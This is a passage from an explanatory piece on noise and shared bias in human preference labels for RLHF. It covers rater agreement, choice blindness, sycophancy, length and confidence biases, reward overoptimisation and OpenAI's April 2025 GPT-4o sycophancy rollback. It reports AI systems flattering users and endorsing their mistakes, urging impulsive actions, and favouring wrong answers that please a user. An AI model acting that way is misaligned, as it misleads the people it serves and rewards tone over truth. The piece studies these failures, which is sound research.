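The equation has a second solution, q = 0.16, because two people who are usually wrong agree just as often as two people who are usually right. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If both labellers always choose the longer reply, they agree every time but are right only as often as the longer reply is better. Without independence, two equally accurate labellers who agree on 73% of pairs could each be right anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5% of the time. Each is right on half of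 the 27% of pairs where they disagree, and on the other 73% they could both be right every time or both wrong every time. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate the labellers can be, but agreement is no evidence of accuracy if they share their errors.

For ratings on a scale, a near miss should count for less than a large gap. Quadratic weighted kappa handles this by weighting each disagreement by the square of its size. Researchers also use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies, and not from differences between the raters or from noise. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Averaging k raters raises it to

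k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

so three raters with an ICC of 0.25 reach 0.50 together. The ICC also depends on the replies. If they are all about equally good, the ICC will be low even when raters rarely differ by more than a point.

### Agreement in preference datasets

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is one of the best-known preference datasets. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's labellers about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would have been right about 75% of the time. Wu also had 50 new people compare pairs from the dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time.

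*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two later datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labellers each. Labellers preferred opposite replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where no one had more than a slight preference.

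The original release of HelpSteer2 contained less disagreement than this because its creators had removed the samples that labellers disagreed on most. Many developers don't report labeller agreement, so outsiders usually can't tell how noisy the labels behind a given model are.

### Three psychiatrists rate mental-health answers

Hiring experts does not necessarily make labels consistent. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers that four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, gave to invented messages from people with mental-health symptoms. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it.

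The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single psychiatrist was between 0.087 and 0.295 on every factor, and 0.269 over all the ratings together. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall figure to 0.525, which is still only fair reliability.

The lowest value, 0.087, was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of what an AI system can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this factor. Of the 170 answers that one colleague rated 4, this psychiatrist rated 163 a 2.

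Interviews afterwards showed that the two psychiatrists scored answers differently because they were applying different rules. The stricter one gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI system and not a professional. The other was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 from one and a 2 from the other gives a 3, which follows neither rule. More practice might have got them to apply the same rule, but someone would have had to decide which rule to use.

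Part of the low agreement comes from differences in strictness, which matter less for preference comparisons. The version of the ICC that Jafari and colleagues used falls if one rater always scores a point lower than another. But the two raters can still prefer the same answer, so a constant gap would disappear if the developer converted each rater's scores into comparisons. The researchers also report a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of −0.203 on the boundaries factor, which they interpret as raters scoring in opposite directions. A difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −1, though neither had ranked any answer above another. The ICC on this factor is slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists weakly agreed about which answers were better. Still,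 the scores of a rater who gives 92% of answers the same score yield few preferences.

Disagreement was greatest on some of the most serious cases. Jafari and colleagues measured it by how far an answer's ratings typically were from their average. It was 0.602 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The abstract lists suicide and self-harm first, but hallucinations are slightly higher in the paper's table. The gap between suicide and ADHD is about 0.14 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), so the pattern is probably real but small.

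The study has only three raters, all trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues present it as proof that such disagreement can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a 5 on its two harm factors means the most harm or the least, so its description of one psychiatrist as the strictest throughout is uncertain. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how consistently they would rate the same answer again.

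### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether labellers notice changes to their own choices, using a method from psychology called a choice-blindness experiment. The experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice. In the original psychology experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

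Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and had each of them compare 20 pairs of AI replies. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed the participant one reply on a new page, said they had selected it as the better one, and asked why. On four of these pages, each participant saw the reply they had rejected. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant had chosen a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

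People's written explanations are more informative than the 9%. In 21% of the swaps, the explanation described the reply on the screen, so the person was justifying a choice they had not made. In 34.5%, it described the reply they had chosen, which was no longer visible. These people remembered something about their choice even though they didn't report the swap. In another 35.5%, the explanation was too vague to match to either reply, such as "Good response. I like it".

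The participants had no reason to distrust the page, which showed only one reply. Someone could also forget the wording of a reply and still prefer it on a second reading. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labellers are often only weakly aware of what they chose, but it does not show that they would choose differently if asked again. Wu lists that test as future work. The 91% figure is also not an error rate for ordinary labelling, where nobody swaps the replies.

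In an experiment separate from the one with people, Wu flipped a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result to measure how much damage wrong labels do. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies for a small reward model (86 million parameters). For a larger one (2 billion), it took about 33%.

This barely showed up in pairwise accuracy, the measure developers commonly use to judge a reward model. Pairwise accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons in which the model gives the labeller's choice the higher score. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. The drops were small largely because random errors shrink the gap between two scores long before they reverse the order, and accuracy depends only on the order. A developer who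 looks only at accuracy could therefore miss a lot of noise.

The dataset also contained errors before the flips. Wu estimates the original error rate at 10 to 15%, but the 63% agreement suggests a rate nearer 25% if errors are independent.

When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, the reward model stayed largely intact, but flipping the 30% with the narrowest gaps almost destroyed it. This is a concern because labellers are probably least consistent on close pairs. However, an inconsistent labeller would still get about half of those pairs right, whereas Wu flipped all of them.

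Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate replies, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, because such labels carry no information about which reply was preferred. The corrupted reward model's own scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of eight even when the numbers are unrelated to quality. A rising reward score is therefore not evidence that the replies are getting better.

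AI judges would not necessarily choose more consistently than people. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred a reply they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, but they could see their earlier reasoning. When that reasoning was removed, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%. Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical model switched in 91% of cases.

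### Preferences made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that some labels don't record a preference the labeller held before being asked. Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. People with no opinion often give an answer anyway, to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

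People also construct preferences as they answer, using whatever considerations come to mind. They choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same treatment is described as having a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should discard non-attitudes, but respond to constructed preferences by improving the question. A noise model that treats both as random variation around a true value would not distinguish them.

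Two datasets of ratings on scales up to 100 include examples of labellers contradicting themselves. In PRISM, where people rate AI replies, one labeller scored the same friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one labeller gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing.

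Most ratings were more consistent than these. When PluriHarms labellers rated two requests with the same meaning, 71% of their scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. In PRISM, scores for near-identical material differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given very different scores to exactly the same reply. They judged that 57% were non-attitudes and 32% were constructed preferences. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the percentages don't apply to labels in general.

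The "Hello" ratings may also reflect a problem with the scale. A greeting has no obvious score out of 100, but the same labeller might reliably prefer a friendly greeting to a rude one, so preference comparisons could be more consistent than ratings.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of labellers rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. A simpler explanation is that someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering out inconsistent labellers would favour strict raters however carefully they had thought. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces a better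 reward model.

If labels recorded settled preferences, the same person would give the same answer weeks later, after a harmless rewording, and with the replies in the opposite order. Their answers to related questions would also be consistent with each other and would predict what they choose outside the study. Such findings would count against the argument. Ghafouri and colleagues expect many comparisons to pass these tests, particularly when one reply is clearly better. They worry more about value-laden judgements, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

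A labeller can also have a real preference and still be somewhat inconsistent. If they pick A 75% of the time, it is reasonable to say they weakly prefer A and to train on that, as long as their choices don't vary with something irrelevant such as the wording. Inattention is another possible explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on content and wording more than they would if people were clicking carelessly.

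Checking whether labellers repeat their own answers also doesn't reveal differences in how they interpret a criterion. If one labeller always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "comforting", each would give the same answers next month and they would still disagree.

### Mistakes and differences of value

Disagreement between labellers may mean that one of them is wrong, or that they want different things. To find out which is more common, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs that labellers disagreed on in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted them by apparent cause. The table gives the most common causes. The percentages overlap because a pair can have several causes.

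| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply is 356 words long and the other is 53. Sensible people could easily disagree about which reply is better.

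Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not labelling mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text and did not interview the labellers. A labeller who wanted more detail and one who was merely impressed by a long reply would look the same in this data. Sorting the disagreements by cause also took judgement, and when three of the researchers independently sorted the same 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement reached a kappa of just under 0.6.

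Standard reward models largely fail to reflect these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its scores for the two replies differed by an average of 1.57 points when labellers agreed on the winner, and by 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A language model trained on its scores would therefore learn one side's preference almost as strongly as one they all share.

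Because comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with far more at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate this with a hypothetical company whose chatbot advises high-school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would slightly prefer to read about something else, so they outvote the students the grant is meant for.

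Suppose that 60% of students are better off by 1 unit if the chatbot leaves the grant out, and 40% are worse off by 10 units because they never learn how they could afford college. Leaving it out makes students worse off by 3.4 units on average, but it wins 60% of the votes, so the reward model gives it the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the student's income hidden context, their term for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. A labeller's identity is usually hidden context, and so is the instruction they were following if a developer mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The researchers prove that a reward model fitted to labels with hidden context ranks replies by their Borda count, which is a reply's average probability of beating each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons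 between all pairs of replies, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

With only two replies, the Borda count is simple majority rule, but with more it can rank a reply above one that most labellers prefer. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most labellers prefer A to B. If C were not in the data, A would score higher.

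Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives labellers an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

Asking people for numerical ratings instead of choices would avoid some of these problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to such ratings by least squares recovers the average value of each reply, which in the Pell Grant example would favour including the information. But this only works if a 10 means the same to everyone, and the ratings that Jafari and Ghafouri studied give little reason to expect that.

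Siththaranjan's and Zhang's teams both propose reward models that predict a spread of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A developer can take a wide spread as a sign that labellers may be divided, but someone still has to decide how the chatbot should respond in those cases.

### Labellers who use AI or choose badly on purpose

Everything so far assumes that labellers are trying to do the job. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some of them had used a chatbot to do it for them. Three people doing contract work for OpenAI across several projects told Cox that the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two of them said that companies had dismissed people for it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity"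 of their work.

An internal document that Cox obtained tells contractors who check others' work not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell anyone what made them suspicious. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

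A fourth contractor, who had worked on training models for "various AI companies", told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random, or deliberately chose the worst output. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

These four anonymous accounts don't show how common AI use is or whether any sabotage affected OpenAI's models. But the two kinds of misconduct would have different effects. Suppose honest labellers pick the better reply 75% of the time, which is 25 percentage points above an even split. If 5% of labels came instead from people choosing at random, that margin would shrink to about 24 points. If those people always chose the worse reply, it would shrink to about 21. The fourth contractor is probably right that one such person makes little difference.

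Agreement checks could miss labellers who use AI. If many of them use the same chatbot, they will share its errors and agree with each other more than honest labellers do, so the checks could rate them as more reliable.

### Weighting labellers by reliability

One remedy is to give more weight to better labellers, whom a developer can sometimes identify without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of balanced pairs, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%. If their errors are independent, only one set of better-than-chance accuracies fits all three figures: Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cleo 60%. The best way to combine their votes is to weight each by the logarithm of the odds that the person is right. Ana's vote then counts for 2.20 and Cleo's for 0.41, so Ana would outweigh five people like Cleo.

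Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply a richer version of this idea to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They estimate how often each labeller answers "A", "B" or "tie" when the true answer is A, B or a tie. Their program estimates the true answers, uses them to estimate each labeller's reliability, uses those reliability estimates to improve its estimates of the true answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It drops pairs it classifies as ties and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable labellers agree. On MultiPref, it classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple vote-counting.

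The gains from weighting are mostly modest. With direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, weighting raised the win rate of a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Some other combinations of model and training method gained much more, and a few lost about a point or less. The largest gains came with a training method called SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without weighting. Training on that dataset with SimPO cut Llama 3's raw win rate on another benchmark from 31.6% to 12.3% without weighting, and to 25.6% with it.

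HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labellers, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label on every pair as coming from one person, the second as coming from another, and so on. The improvement on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that the method found reliable labellers.

The method assumes that each comparison has one true answer and that most labellers are better than chance at choosing it. The second assumption is necessary because the agreement figures for Ana, Ben and Cleo fit another solution equally well, in which they are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, and nothing in the labels can rule that solution out.

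In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when that assumption fails. Their method gives each labeller a trust value, which replaces β in the noisy-rational model and can be negative. A reliable labeller gets a positive value, and a random one gets a value near zero. Someone who consistently picks the worse option gets a negative value, which reverses their labels and makes them useful. But, as with the two solutions for Ana, Ben and Cleo, the labels fit the true ranking and its opposite equally well.

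Training starts by treating all labellers as equally reliable, so the majority determines which ranking the program learns. Hosseini and colleagues ran 200 simulations of each mix of labellers. With three reliable labellers and one adversarial labeller, who always favoured the worse option, the program recovered the correct ranking in every run. With one reliable labeller and three adversarial ones, it never recovered the correct ranking and came to treat the adversarial labellers as reliable. In simulations with ten labellers, the program almost always succeeded when reliable labellers outnumbered adversarial ones, and failed when they didn't.

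Labellers who share a bias could easily be a majority, even though saboteurs are unlikely to be. In the earlier example where length made the worse reply more appealing, 57% of labellers chose it. A labeller who consistently wasn't swayed by length would disagree with most of the others, so the program would rate them as less reliable and give their correct votes less weight. It would do the same to the low-income students who want to hear about the Pell Grant.

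## What do models learn when labellers share the same bias?

A bias that labellers share can pass through the reward model to the language model, no matter how many labels the developer collects. Researchers have traced this effect for three biases: preferences for long replies, confident wording, and agreement with the user.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the bias towards length at each stage of RLHF, using language models with 7 billion parameters and three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and counts the answer with more upvotes as the better one. RLCD has no human labels, because its creators generated the better and worse replies automatically, for example by telling a model to be unhelpful.

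| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
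| Win rate when length was the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

(Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.)

In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time. Yet the scores from the reward model trained on those choices had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, where 1 would mean that scores rose in a straight line with length. This seems to be because length is much easier to learn than anything else in the labels. The reward model gave similar scores to the two answers in most training pairs. When the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most cases where the model gave a much higher score to the answer people had rejected.

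RLHF then more than doubled the length of the WebGPT answers. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, Singhal and colleagues compared answers from before and after training whose lengths were within 20 tokens of each other. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly any better after training than before.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only length, giving the highest score to answers of a set target length. Models trained on this formula did about as well as models trained on the learned reward. AI judges decided the win rates, and the researchers acknowledge that these judges may also favour longer answers. But length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the formula (141 tokens against 118), yet these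 longer answers won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to make them more descriptive.

Some newer reward models are instead biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of RewardBench 2, a leaderboard for reward models. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, the models chose between a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length, then between the same wrong answer and the correct answer padded to an average of nearly 480 words. A reward model without a length bias would pick the correct answer equally often both times. The oldest model picked it far more often when it was padded, while several newer ones picked it less often. The developers of these newer models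 had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

There is less evidence about formatting. The disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined show that labellers respond to formatting, but not that they all respond the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists redundant whitespace and invented supporting details among the features that distort reward scores.

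### Confident wording

Labellers also tend to trust text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each output, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

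| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that assertive writing made the models more accurate, when it came with about twice as many errors as cautious writing. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The researchers concede that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing, but it would take a lot of bias to produce a gap of 22 percentage points.

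When another group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the output sounded. Good answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't establish that an assertive tone raises ratings. In an earlier part of the study, a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. A reward model fitted to such ratings would therefore get a fairly weak signal about facts and possibly a strong one about tone.

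Hosking and colleagues also looked for the effect in a trained model. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs people rated just as highly. They rightly call this evidence preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways.

Fein and colleagues found the same bias in five current reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. All five generally scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Hedging the correct answer instead reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on these scores would lose reward for expressing doubt, even when that doubt was justified.

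### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the most discussed bias, and the evidence on its origin has become more complicated since 2023. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported it in all five AI assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A user who suggested a wrong answer while saying "I'm really not sure" reduced an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

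To see whether labellers were encouraging models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They estimated how much each feature affected the labeller's choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, so the labels rewarded both accuracy and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

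The researchers used 266 common misconceptions to test whether the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 would score a correction above a reply that endorsed the misconception. The endorsement outscored a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually outscored the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who didn't hold the misconception themselves and couldn't look anything up also usually chose the explained correction, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test hard on purpose by picking each endorsement from 4,096 candidates, choosing the one that a similar reward model scored highest.

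The effect on trained models was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly praised writing that users said they liked and increasingly repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated fewer of these mistakes than unselected replies did. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. They concluded only that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

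Two studies from 2026 suggest that labellers' bias towards agreeable replies may be small. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues used an AI judge to score how far replies in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the chosen reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which was labelled by people in five countries. In many cases, the agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

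The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the choices favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but slightly favoured the less agreeable reply in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of who is choosing, but it is some evidence against a general human preference for flattery.

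In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined when sycophancy appears in training. They tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3), whose developers had released copies from each stage, on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's score on each benchmark was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on agreement with users' opinions, came later, from reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks.

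This is good evidence that preference comparisons weren't the main source of sycophancy in these three models. But labellers' tastes could still have entered through supervised fine-tuning, because larger models that had themselves been through preference training generated many of the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also found, using a measure based on the models' internal activity, that the chosen replies in the preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

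Current reward models still favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model did worst and one of the newer models did best, but another recent model still favoured the wrong answer 58% of the time.

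### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A labeller is calibrated if they are right in 70% of the comparisons they feel 70% sure about, and a language model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy, because someone who guesses every answer to a true-or-false quiz and claims to be 50% sure each time is calibrated but right only about half the time.

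Labellers who miss errors in confident text can train a model out of calibration. Suppose a labeller gives a confident answer 1 point if it seems right and −1 if they notice that it is wrong, and gives a hedged answer 0. The model has a probability p of being right, and the labeller notices a share c of wrong answers. The average score for a confident answer is

1 − 2c(1 − p)

If the labeller notices every error, the average reward for sounding confident is above zero only when p is more than 50%, so the model does best to sound confident when it is more likely right than wrong. If the labeller notices three quarters of errors, the average reward is above zero whenever p is above 33%. If they notice fewer than half, it is always above zero. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers reported factual errors in assertive outputs at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. With c at 0.09,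 sounding confident earns an average reward of 0.82 even when the answer is certain to be wrong.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to different answers, rather than from its wording. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" reported that the pre-trained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, and that post-training made the match worse.

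RLHF can cause this kind of loss even if labellers have no bias. The balance between reward and drift penalty is best when each reply's probability is proportional to

p_start × exp(r/β)

Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, the reward model scores A higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Full training would raise A's probability to about 95%. A still has a 70% chance of being correct, so the model's probabilities no longer show how likely its answers are to be right.

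Fein and colleagues measured calibration in reward models by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and noting which version scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would score the high-confidence version highest on questions it gets right. The correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from almost zero to 0.35. The researchers then reduced the influence of the stated confidence on the reward model's internal activity. This raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but a 50% stronger correction left that model with almost no correlation. For two other models, the original correction cut the correlation by more than half, and only a weaker one avoided this drop. A developer would need questions with known answers to find the right strength for each reward model.

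### Overoptimisation

The harder a developer trains against a reward model, the more its errors matter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against the smaller models, and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

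One way they optimised was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. They found that true quality, compared with the starting model, follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β (unrelated to the drift penalty) sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the improvement.

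With α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality is d − 0.2d². It peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, then falls to zero at d = 5, where the chosen replies are no better than the starting model's. Further optimisation makes them worse. The reward model's score can keep rising throughout.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, provided no two replies tie. Picking the best of 64 replies therefore gives d = 1.78 and a quality of 1.15, already close to the peak. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 replies, and getting back to zero takes about 200 billion. Best-of-n sampling is therefore fairly safe in this example. Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities directly and can move much further from the starting point. (Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve to it.)

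The law describes the errors a reward model makes in learning its labels, not errors in the labels themselves. If the large reward model had favoured long replies, its preference for length would have counted as true quality. When human labellers share a bias, the labels contain errors and the reward model makes further errors in learning them. A developer who stops at the peak of the curve avoids the reward model's own errors, but quality at that peak is still defined by the labellers' biased judgements.

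### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which worried OpenAI more. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. To limit the damage, it changed the system prompt late that night, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

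OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including fresher data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats). It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

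A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1 higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the candid reply is ahead by 0.35. If it has 40%, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.10. The order reverses when the weight passes one third, although neither signal has changed. (OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

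A user's thumbs-up is a different kind of label from a paid labeller's judgement. The labeller usually sees at least two replies, follows written guidelines and has no personal stake in the answer. OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily, for instance, have instructions to mark sycophancy down. A user usually sees one reply, chooses whether to rate it, and may be the person whose plan or opinion it praises. Users know better than any labeller what they wanted, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who is wrong can't be expected to press thumbs-down on a reply that pleases them by saying they are right.

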